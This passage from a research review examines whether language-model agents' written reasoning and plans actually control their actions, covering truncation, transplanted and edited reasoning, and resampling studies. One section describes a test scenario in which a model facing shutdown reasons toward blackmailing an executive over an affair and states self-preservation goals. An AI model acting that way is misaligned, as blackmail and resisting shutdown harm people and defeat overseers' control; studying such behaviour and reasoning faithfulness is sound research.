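Whether reasoning has become more useful depends on whether one measures the gap in success rates or the share of failures that reasoning prevents. Suppose the success rate rises from 40% to 80% when the agent acts immediately and from 50% to 90% when it reasons first. The gap stays at 10 points, but reasoning at first prevents one in six failures and later prevents half of them. Forcing an immediate action may also disrupt a model that has always reasoned first, which would make the gap larger than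 the benefit of the reasoning itself.

### When the reasoning conflicts with the prompt

Jingyu Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that led to a different action. They cut the trace off at various points and forced the model to act. Models from later in training more often kept the action that the original prompt suggested. This happened on all three benchmarks, and also with reinforcement learning and the Llama model. The researchers take this as a sign that the final action increasingly depends on the prompt.

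Another explanation is that the models had become better at detecting reasoning that did not fit the situation. An agent holding a tomato should ignore a paragraph about finding a bar of soap, but it might still follow plausible reasoning about the tomato. A fairer test would change one relevant step in the model's own reasoning, as some experiments on transplanted and edited reasoning do.

### The attention and gradient account

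Agent prompts are usually much longer than the reasoning that follows them. Jingyu Liu and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the model's attention during action prediction went to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. They argue that this also affects what the model learns. For one attention head,

∂Lₜ/∂vᵢ = αₜ,ᵢ δₜ,

where Lₜ is the error in predicting the action token at position t, vᵢ is the information that the head takes from token i, αₜ,ᵢ is the attention that it pays to that token, and δₜ is the effect of a change in the head's output on the error. A token that receives twice as much attention therefore receives twice as large a correction through this route. If the prompt already predicts the action well, training mostly strengthens the direct link between them.

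They also measured the gradients directly and found that the prompt received about 73% of the total in ALFWorld, 77% to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% in BFCL. On mathematics and science questions with short prompts, agreement between the two kinds of action did not rise much during training, which is what the account would predict.

Jingyu Liu and colleagues say that these totals measure total influence, not influence per token, so they do not show that a word of the prompt influences the action more than a word of reasoning. If a prompt has 900 tokens and the reasoning has 100, and the prompt gets 80% of the attention, each reasoning token gets more than twice as much as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues also claim that the prompt dominates by more than its length would imply, because it supplies over half of the positions with the highest attention. But a prompt that makes up most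 of the text would supply over half of those positions even if prompt and reasoning tokens were equally likely to receive high attention.

### Training less on the action

If learning to predict actions strengthens the link from the prompt to the action, training less on actions should weaken it. Jingyu Liu and colleagues tested this by scoring the model only on the reasoning, not the final action, in a random 30% of the training examples. They left the rest unchanged.

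Performance on unfamiliar tasks improved in most settings. With reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 44% to 52% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 86% to 89%. The advantage of CoT actions generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed. Further training also no longer made the models harder to redirect with a conflicting trace.

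These changes support the proposed mechanism, but the amount of masking made surprisingly little difference. In supervised training on ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55% with no masking, 61% with 10% of examples masked, 63% with 30%, and 60% with 70%. If masking works by weakening the link from prompt to action, scores might be expected to vary more with the amount of masking. Some of the benefit may instead come from less overfitting to the actions in the training data.

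### How often to plan

So far, the choice has been between thinking and not thinking, but an agent can also write a plan and follow it for several steps. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the benefit of writing a new plan as

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)],

where c is the current context, V is the reward that the agent can expect from there, and E averages over the new plans it might write. Replanning is worthwhile when A exceeds its cost. The cost includes the extra text and time, and also the instability that comes from changing course too often.

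One study tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a graph that the agent explores while seeing only its surroundings. The agent planned at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both environments, it did best when it planned at intermediate frequencies. In the graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. Experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with TextWorld, a set of text adventures, showed the same general pattern. This fits Bratman's argument that plans are useful partly because people do not keep reconsidering them.

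Whether planning helped also depended on training. Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 games played by the 70B model. One version learned from the plans and actions, and another from the same actions with the plans deleted. The version trained with plans got further in the game and kept its lead after reinforcement learning. Among agents that skipped this initial training, the one that planned did worse after reinforcement learning than the one that only acted.

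Penalising the agent for the length of its plans made it plan less, without much loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agent had internalised its planning, so that its weights now did what the written plans had done before. But the penalty may only have removed plans that were never useful. One could test this by forbidding the trained agent to write plans and comparing it with the agent that learned from actions alone. If the agent trained to plan still did better, learning to plan would have given it a skill that it could use without writing plans.

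The trained agent completed only 20% of its plans, according to a language model judge, and discarded 41% after appropriate replanning. But it could follow plans that a person wrote. With these plans it collected diamonds, which no agent managed alone, and in one game it sealed itself in a cave to survive the night. The person could see what was happening and contributed knowledge of the game, so this was more a demonstration than a controlled test. Still, it indicates that a written plan can make the agent do things it does not do by itself.

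### How far ahead to plan

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that plan all the calls in advance. The agents answered questions about databases and documents, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In the full plan, the agent looks up Google's employee count, finds Instagram's parent company, looks up its employee count, and compares the two. Later steps refer to earlier results by step number, so the model can write the plan before it knows any of the answers.

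The software then runs the plan without calling the model again, unless a step fails. If one does, the software gives the model a record of what has happened so far, and the model writes a new plan. Otani and colleagues found no statistical evidence that choosing one step at a time was more accurate, even for questions with longer chains or more branches, or with tools that needed more precise requests. Planning in advance used a third to a half as many tokens.

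Ordinary code executes the plan, so the result concerns only whether the model needs to reconsider after every observation. It apparently does not for these questions, because their wording largely determines the sequence of steps. New observations matter more in ALFWorld, where the agent has to find out where things are, and Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step planning may be better for exploratory tasks.

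Their models included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but they varied only how far ahead the models planned. The comparisons that removed thinking altogether used older or smaller models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3. Those comparisons do not show how much worse the strongest models of 2026 would perform if they had to act without writing anything first.

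## Swapping or editing the text an agent reasons with

Replacing an agent's reasoning is a stronger test than deleting it, because after a deletion the model may silently work out the same thing again. The replacement text supports a different choice. If the agent makes that choice, then text in that position can control what the agent chooses.

Editing an agent's reasoning can change its action even if the original reasoning made no difference, so an edit's effect does not show whether the agent's own text normally controls what it does. In an ordinary run, the reasoning and the rest of the context usually favour the same action, because the model wrote the reasoning after reading that context. Suppose an agent would write a failing test whether or not its reasoning recommended one. It might skip the test if an experimenter inserted a paragraph arguing that tests are a waste of time.

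### When a choice settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a 9×9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. It reasoned, typically for about 1,500 tokens, and then moved left, right, up or down.

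The researchers tracked how each choice formed by cutting the reasoning off at up to 80 points and making the model answer immediately. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the model's preferred action never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the action finally taken rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter, and the preferred action changed six times on average before it settled.

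Okcu and colleagues could identify a written conclusion in 753 decisions. In nearly all of them, the model's preferred move had stabilised earlier, typically 523 tokens before the conclusion. Much of the later reasoning therefore seems to describe or check a choice already made. But the point of commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, it went on to prefer a different action, at least briefly, in 8.9% of cases.

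Some of the early commitments may owe little to reasoning, because the model was biased towards moving right from the start and did not have to change its preference. Before the model wrote anything, its eventual choice had a probability of 0.66 if it was a move to the right, but 0.14 if it was a move up or down. Decisions to move right also settled earliest, 39% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 61% for moves down.

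### Transplanted reasoning and a single added sentence

Okcu and colleagues next gave the model the grid from one decision and the opening of the reasoning from a second decision, which had ended in a different move. They again made the model answer immediately. It gave the move from the second decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on whether they had inserted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. The move it had originally made on the grid received only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the answer in 5.8% of cases.

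The shortest transplants had a surprisingly large effect. In undisturbed runs, the move eventually chosen had a probability of only about 0.35 after the first tenth of the reasoning, yet a similar opening transplanted to a different grid gave the donor's move a probability of about 0.6. The bias towards moving right might explain part of this difference. If many donors had moved right, their move would have had a high probability on these grids even without the transplanted text. Forcing an answer on the same grids with no reasoning would show how much the transplant added. The bias is less of a concern for the longest transplants, because the donor's reasoning usually favoured one move strongly by that point.

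A much smaller edit also redirected the model. The researchers added a sentence at 240 points in its reasoning, saying that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the runner-up was not the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Cases in which the model switched to the inserted move (%) |
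|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases, so the recommendation in the added sentence caused most of the effect and the interruption only a little. New text can still change a model's choice after it reaches a commitment point, since the majority of its most confident choices changed.

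However, the inserted sentence states an answer immediately before the model has to give one, so a model that merely repeats the last conclusion in its context would behave the same way as one that bases its decision on the reasoning. A stricter test would insert a false fact, such as a wall directly above the agent, and leave the model to work out what follows. Forcing an immediate answer also prevented the model from rechecking the grid and rejecting the sentence, which it might have done in an ordinary run. Jingyu Liu and colleagues also found that conflicting reasoning redirected their agents less often later in training.

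### Facts, conclusions and activations

The model often changed its preferred move without changing its answers about the grid. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning to ask about nearby walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with any of these answers becoming correct or incorrect. In three failures they examined closely, the agent walked into a wall after correctly answering that the way was blocked.

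They also tried to measure this disconnection between information and action. From the model's activations, which are the numbers that the network computes for each token, they estimated how likely the model thought it was to be in each state. From its past moves, they estimated how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap of a move a is the value lost by not choosing the best single move given those beliefs:

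R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s, g is the value of that state, and E averages over the states that the model might think it is in. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model acted immediately and 0.268 after reasoning, even though its position became harder to read from its activations. So reasoning may help mainly by connecting what the model knows to a move. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and these predicted only 29% and 45% of unseen moves.

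Editing the model's activations had much less effect than editing the text. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, where another program could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the entire state across those 12 tokens with a donor's produced the donor's move in 20.8% of cases.

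The activations still matter, because any effect of the text has to pass through them. The readout predicted how decided the model was, not which move it preferred, so these activations may not have been the right ones to edit. The edits also left the reasoning text in the context, usually including many earlier tokens from which the model could recover its original choice. Okcu and colleagues had no steering pattern known to work on this model, so they could not check whether their method could work.

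### Why this is not a test of a standing plan

The grid-world agent never has a written plan in the sense used here. It may reason that it should fetch the key and then go down to the door, but that text is gone by the next move. The agent can manage without the text, as in the earlier example of a maze with a full map. The experiments therefore show that step reasoning can control the next action, but not whether a plan can control an action forty steps later.

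A closer test would leave a route in the agent's context, swap it for one from another run, and look at the agent's moves ten or twenty steps later. By then, many new observations would follow the plan in the context. Testing more than one grid layout and a stronger model would also be useful.

### Edits with one correct consequence

It is often unclear what a model should do after someone edits its reasoning. If an experimenter changes one sentence in a paragraph about a bug, the other sentences may still support the original fix. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer.

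In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one example, the student earned seven points. The researchers changed one true item to false, left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and asked the model to continue from the edited rubric. It correctly gave six points. Seven would not have been a reasonable interpretation of the edited rubric, which had only six true items.

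Another task uses traces that list the value of each variable in a short computer program, line by line. One program adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 in the trace to 7, the trace then implies an answer of 14. The remaining tasks use yes-or-no questions to check a claim and database-style queries to check a statement against a table.

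Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models and switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. Their main measure is how often a model's answer fitted the intermediate text both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, this rate was on average about 20 percentage points lower than the rate at which answers fitted the text before the edit. They conclude that such text influences models as context, but that models do not reliably base their answers on it.

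This measure exaggerates the problem because it requires the model to succeed twice. A model that applies the rule correctly 85% of the time, independently on each attempt, will succeed both times only 72% of the time, even if it always relies on the rubric. Comparing the two success rates avoids this. These are the percentages for the three largest models.

| Task | Qwen 3 32B, before edit | After edit | Llama 3.1 70B, before edit | After edit | Qwen 3 235B, before edit | After edit |
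|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubrics | 85 | 86 | 70 | 77 | 83 | 83 |
| Fact-checking questions | 85 | 60 | 81 | 74 | 45 | 12 |
| Table queries | 57 | 71 | 47 | 64 | 66 | 77 |
| Program traces | 66 | 27 | 60 | 47 | 74 | 17 |

On the rubrics, the largest models followed edited text as reliably as their own. They failed mostly on fact-checking and program traces, where they can often find the answer without the intermediate text. The program is still in the prompt, so a model that is good at code can work out the result from the program and ignore the trace. This may be why Qwen 3 235B did best before the edit and worst after it. Harder arithmetic probably doesn't explain the failure in the example above, since doubling 7 is about as easy as doubling 4.

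### Failing to apply the text and declining to use it

A fixed rule shows when a model has failed to update its answer, but the model may have failed because it could not apply the rule. To test this, Somov and colleagues had a software tool apply the rule, so the model only had to pass it the rubric, query or trace. With the tool, the difference between their two measures fell below three percentage points for most combinations of model and task. They conclude that much of the apparent failure came from difficulty applying the rule.

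This seems especially likely in the fact-checking task. The grading instructions state the rule, but the fact-checking instructions only tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist, so it has to infer from examples how a mix of yes and no answers becomes a verdict. The result with the tool still needs careful interpretation, because copying text into a tool call is easier than using it to reach a decision. For program traces, Somov and colleagues think the tool worked because it stopped the model from answering from the program alone.

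The model may also have treated the edited text as an error. The standard prompt did not mention that someone might have changed the text, and the original material, which contradicted the edit, was still available. Under the strongest instructions, which were to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth, Qwen 3 32B followed edited fact-checking answers 84% of the time, up from 60%. But Qwen 3 8B's rate fell from 41% to 28%, and the instructions did not help consistently across models.

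Further training on preferred answers that followed the edits worked better on some tasks. It raised the rate at which Qwen 3 8B succeeded both before and after an edit from 52% to 73% on the rubrics, but left the rate at about 30% on fact-checking. Training therefore partly determines how closely a model follows its intermediate text, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

### An unchanged answer in Project Ariadne

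The possibility that a model has rejected an edit is a bigger problem when the experimenter plants an error. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) did this with an agent based on GPT-4o that answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. It replaced the first step of the agent's reasoning with one that contradicted it, let the agent write the later steps again, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge how similar the new answer was to the original.

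Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness when the answers were sufficiently similar despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, he changed the first step to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent's final answer stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. Khanzadeh interprets such cases as "reasoning theater", in which the model answers from what it learned in training rather than from the written steps.

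The size of the study is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 76.7% in its discussion comes from an audit of 30 traces. The rates for the separate subjects cannot all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 more.

A more serious problem with the design is that the agent writes the later steps afresh, so it can notice the false statement, correct it and still reach the right answer. Khanzadeh accepts that this often happened, but still regards the reasoning in these cases as unfaithful because the edited step made almost no difference to the answer. This only shows that the agent could recover from the edit. It might have needed to write the correction to do so, in which case the answer would have depended on its written reasoning.

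Mathematics may have had a lower violation rate because the agent found those errors harder to detect. It can recognise a false claim about the climate from memory, but it may have to redo a calculation to find a false intermediate result. The difference may also reflect a real dependence on written steps. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) alters a model's internal activations, rather than planting errors, to estimate how much the reasoning influences the answer. In pilot tests, this influence was close to zero for many question-answering items and reached 0.56 for some logic problems. These results agree with Khanzadeh's broad pattern using a different method.

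### Open and silent corrections

Models also recover from errors that nobody planted. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In one example, the model ignored the supplied text and used something it remembered, which happened to be right. In another, it partly recognised its mistake in a later step and changed its conclusion.

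If a model writes a correction to an error in its reasoning and then answers in line with it, the correction may have caused the answer. If it answers correctly without writing a correction, something other than the stated steps must have supplied the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives an example in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

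It is uncertain how common silent corrections are in ordinary reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found evidence of them only on questions that were probably in the model's training data. They may be more common after an experimenter edits the reasoning, because the edit introduces an error the model might never have made.

Reading the text that follows an edit helps to tell the two apart. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserts a misleading element partway through the reasoning and has a judge classify whether the model explicitly corrected it or continued as if nothing had happened. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) lets the model continue after an unhelpful thought and compares its performance with that of an undisturbed run. Running the same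 edit with and without a forced answer would show how strongly the text influences the model at first and how much of that influence remains after further reasoning.

Somov and colleagues found that most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. Error correction doesn't easily explain this, because if models resisted edits mainly because the edits were wrong, they should have followed correct replacements more readily than false ones. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers could make repairs only where the model had already got the intermediate text wrong. Those cases were probably harder, and the same misunderstanding may have affected the final answer.

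### Corrections during a longer task

An agent that acts in an environment has more chances to correct a bad plan, because it can learn from the results of its actions. Suppose an experimenter edits the plan for the 29 February bug, replacing the date module with the currency module. The agent opens the currency module, finds nothing about dates, and goes to the date module. It then submits the same fix as before, so the edit's influence is visible only in the steps the agent took.

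*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, measures a different outcome. It tests whether visible reasoning changes the probability that an agent's final answer is supported by the evidence it has collected. The study keeps that evidence fixed and compares answers given with the original reasoning, with edited reasoning, and with no visible reasoning. Measuring support is useful because an answer can stay the same while its support changes, or change and still be well supported.

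Keeping the evidence fixed also means that any effect must come from how the agent uses the documents, not from which ones it finds. This leaves out one of the main ways a plan could matter in a long task. For example, a plan to check the official documentation may improve the answer only by leading the agent to open the right page.

### Changing a plan without making it worse

One way to avoid prompting a correction is to make an edit that contains no error. *Interventional Grounding Audits* replaces a property in one premise of a logic puzzle with a new symbol, then runs the model again and checks which steps change. The altered premise is as usable as the original, so it contains no error for the model to correct. But this edit changes the problem itself, so it tests whether the reasoning depends on the premises and doesn't show whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

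An experimenter can replace one good option in an agent's plan with another. Suppose the repository already has a file of tests for the date module, and the agent's failing test would work either there or in a new file. One version of the plan specifies the existing file and the other specifies a new one. If the agent's choice follows the plan, the plan has determined something that the task left open. If the agent makes the same choice under both plans, the result is much better evidence that it did not use that line, because neither plan contains an obvious error for it to correct.

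A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent uses its plan in 80% of runs but rejects an obviously bad instruction 90% of the time. If the plan contains such an instruction, the agent will follow it in only 8% of runs, which makes the plan look almost irrelevant. Now suppose the plan specifies whether to put a test in a new file or an existing one, and the agent never rejects either option. In the 20% of runs in which it doesn't use the plan, it creates a new file 30% of the time, so it creates one in 86% of all runs when the plan specifies a new file and in 6% when the plan specifies the existing one. The difference of 80 percentage points equals the share of runs in which the agent uses its plan.

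Both options also need to be reasonably natural for the model. When SWE-agent's plan put patching a bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, so an edit to that order tests the plan against a strong habit. Running the agent several times without a plan would show whether it already chooses each option fairly often. An edit may also contain text the model would rarely write, a problem that *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses by resampling.

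Replacing a step in a plan with an equally good option doesn't show whether the agent would follow a plan against its own judgement. A user who approved a plan to leave the production database alone needs the agent to follow it even when using the database looks easier. Testing this requires a plan that conflicts with what the agent would otherwise prefer and, if the agent departs from the plan, a record of whether it missed the instruction or read it and decided to ignore it.

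## Resampling, and whether an edit changes how the model works

When an experimenter edits a plan, the model reads text it did not write. Even a reasonable new line may not fit the reasoning around it, or may use a phrase the model would almost never produce. The model's response then shows how it handles odd text, which may differ from how it uses its own text. *Thought Branches* calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. Handwritten sentences are off-policy, and so are sentences copied from another run of the same model, because they belong to a different context. Resampling avoids this problem by using only text that the model generates at that point in its reasoning.

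### How resampling works

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure the influence of single sentences in a model's step reasoning. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Some of these continuations start with a sentence that means much the same as the original, so the researchers keep only those that start differently. They also run 100 continuations from just after the original sentence, and compare the answers. In symbols,

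importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where S is the original sentence, T is the sentence that the model writes in its place, and T ≉ S means that the two differ in meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences numerically. A is the final answer when S stays, and A′ is the answer when the model writes T instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

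Take the bug on 29 February again, with made-up numbers. The agent's reasoning contains the sentence "I'll write a failing test first." When that sentence stays, the agent writes the test in 90% of continuations. When it writes something different in meaning at that point, it writes the test in 60%. The importance of the sentence is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 resampled sentences had expressed the same intention as the original. Without the filter for meaning, the agent would write the test in 84% of the comparison runs, and the importance would drop to about 0.02. With the filter, the estimate uses only 20 runs. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten resamples differ in meaning from the original.

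Resampling also deals with the confounding that makes match rates hard to interpret. Both groups of continuations share every word up to the cut, so only random sampling determines whether the model writes the sentence, much as a coin toss assigns patients in a medical trial. Within that context, P(test | sentence) therefore equals P(test | do(sentence)).

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the formula measures how far a sentence moves the answers but not in which direction, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They use a simpler measure called advantage, which is the probability of reaching the original answer after a step minus the probability before it. They do not filter by meaning, so in the example the advantage is 90 − 84 = 6 percentage points.

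### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and had a language model sort the sentences by function. Sentences that state a plan made up 15.5% of the total. They had higher average importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate, as did sentences that express doubt or backtrack. A smaller model based on Llama showed the same ordering.

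Forcing an immediate answer gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation supplies the number the model needs for its answer, but an earlier sentence may already have made that calculation inevitable. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence started a conversion to decimal. That sentence greatly raised the chance of ending at the correct answer, 19. Forced answers did not reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Okcu and colleagues also used forced answers to measure commitment points, so a plan may have fixed the course of the reasoning well before those points.

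Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on another. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so the figure is not an average. Their plan sentences are much narrower than an agent's written plan. A typical one, "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", concerns the next move more than a series of future steps.

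Two measurements from inside the model agree weakly with resampling. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that pick out earlier text, concentrate on plan, doubt and checking sentences. The amount of attention a sentence gets from these heads has a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. The effect of blocking attention to a sentence has a correlation of 0.20 with the same resampling measure. With correlations this low, either measurement could often disagree with resampling about which sentences matter.

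Du and colleagues found a less prominent role for plans. They generated 50 continuations from each step of reasoning by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and fewer were in its longer thinking mode. In correct solutions, planning steps were consequential less often than the leading types, which were steps that expressed doubt, checked earlier work or, in thinking mode, calculated.

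The choice of measure could explain part of this. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have no advantage if the model would have written it anyway. The sentence about the failing test, with its advantage of 6 points, would miss their threshold even though a lot depends on its content. But Bogdan and colleagues found that plan sentences were among those the model most often replaced with something different, so this is a weaker explanation for plans than for calculations. The models also differed in size, and Du and colleagues divided the reasoning into paragraphs instead of sentences.

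Their results suggest that a reader cannot easily pick out the important steps. In one geometry problem, the model said twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Even the best language model judge, when asked to find such steps, scored only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the data. A user who reviews an agent's plan may have similar trouble telling which lines affect what the agent does.

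### Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

*Thought Branches* tested how much it matters whether the model wrote the new text itself. In its main scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The researchers took reasoning that led to blackmail and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. A second scenario involved whistleblowing.

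Inserting sentences from outside the context changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. This table, based on the text just after each insertion, gives the percentage of cases in which the model ignored the sentence or changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on.

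| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, ignored | Blackmail, changed plan | Whistleblowing, ignored | Whistleblowing, changed plan | Mathematics, ignored | Mathematics, changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
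| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did. The large difference in final behaviour must therefore arise mostly later, perhaps because the model drifts back to its original plan after an inserted sentence that does not fit. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, so the advantage of resampling depends on the task.

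Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more relevant. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about getting a passcode and led the model to drop it. Either way, a weak response to a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the model's own text has no influence. Okcu and colleagues did get large effects from a single inserted sentence, but it named a move and the model had to answer immediately.

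### When a deleted plan comes back

A model may write a sentence again after someone removes it. The researchers behind *Thought Branches* therefore kept removing it. They resampled from the original sentence and searched the continuation for anything with a similar meaning. If they found a match, they cut the text there and resampled again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it survives before its content disappears. They then recalculated its importance using only continuations in which the content never returned:

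importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every later sentence j) ‖ p(A) ].

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind in all four models. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, 0.003 is about the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance. The critical planning statements were harder to remove, and their absence had large effects. The ordinary importance measure had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence, presumably because the models kept restoring what the researchers had removed.

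However, importance++ measures more than the influence of one sentence. A model that is not allowed to write anything like "threaten to expose the affair" later can hardly reason its way to sending that threat. The measure therefore shows what happens if the model never states the plan, including immediately before it acts, but it does not show that the first statement of the plan had a lasting effect.

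The same problem affects any experiment that deletes an agent's plan only once. Suppose an agent writes a failing test in 90% of runs when it has stated a plan to do so, and in 30% when it has not. If it restates a deleted plan 80% of the time, it will still write the test in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of runs. The deletion lowers the rate by only 12 percentage points, although stating the plan raises it by 60. Liu and colleagues' runs without an instructed plan may similarly understate the importance of having some plan, since the agent could still write its own.

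A plan that keeps coming back after deletion also fits a fourth causal explanation of the date bug example, in which the bug report may reliably produce the plan and the plan may produce the test. An observer would credit the test to the task alone, and deleting the plan once would seem to confirm this, because the agent would write the plan again and then the test. Only removing the plan each time it returns would show that the agent has to state it at some point.

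### Edits that switch the mechanism

Besides provoking an unusual response, an edit may change which parts of the context the model relies on. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple addition in *Schrödinger's CoT*. The manuscript is Daniel Kang's master's project at Brown University and a submission to the 2026 language modelling conference COLM.

In one experiment, researchers had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers using a fixed series of written steps. To add 435 to 111, the model first gets 511, then adds 30 to get 541, then adds 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one digit in a step, for instance turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match, in this case to 641. On average, it did 39.3% of the time. Near the end, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise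 gave the original one. So the model sometimes used the written steps to compute the result and sometimes wrote them only to justify a result it had reached in another way, even though the steps differed only in their numbers.

The researchers let the model continue freely after the change and labelled a sample of 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In 13%, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that its reasoning led elsewhere. In the other 10%, it added a step that made the error harmless. For example, after the researchers changed 175 to 500 in 252 + 175, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct total.

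Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on the altered step when it was left unedited. They recorded which earlier tokens the model attended to in unedited runs, and forced it to use the same attention pattern after an edit. For the second addition, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could change. When they forced it to use attention patterns from other edited runs, it followed the number only 14.7% of the time, so fixing attention did not by itself cause the increase. The edit seems to have made the model stop relying on a step that it normally uses.

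The result applies to one step of one easy task, and most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern or none. Fixing the attention pattern is an artificial intervention, so 73.3% does not estimate how often the model relies on this step in ordinary runs. Still, the result is a reason to distrust low rates in experiments that plant errors. In Somov and colleagues' program task, for example, Qwen 3 235B may normally have used the trace and switched to the program only when an edit made the trace look wrong.

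Resampled text should trigger this switch less often, because it contains no planted error. Some risk remains, because a model's own continuations can also contain mistakes and contradictions.

### Resampling the steps of an agent

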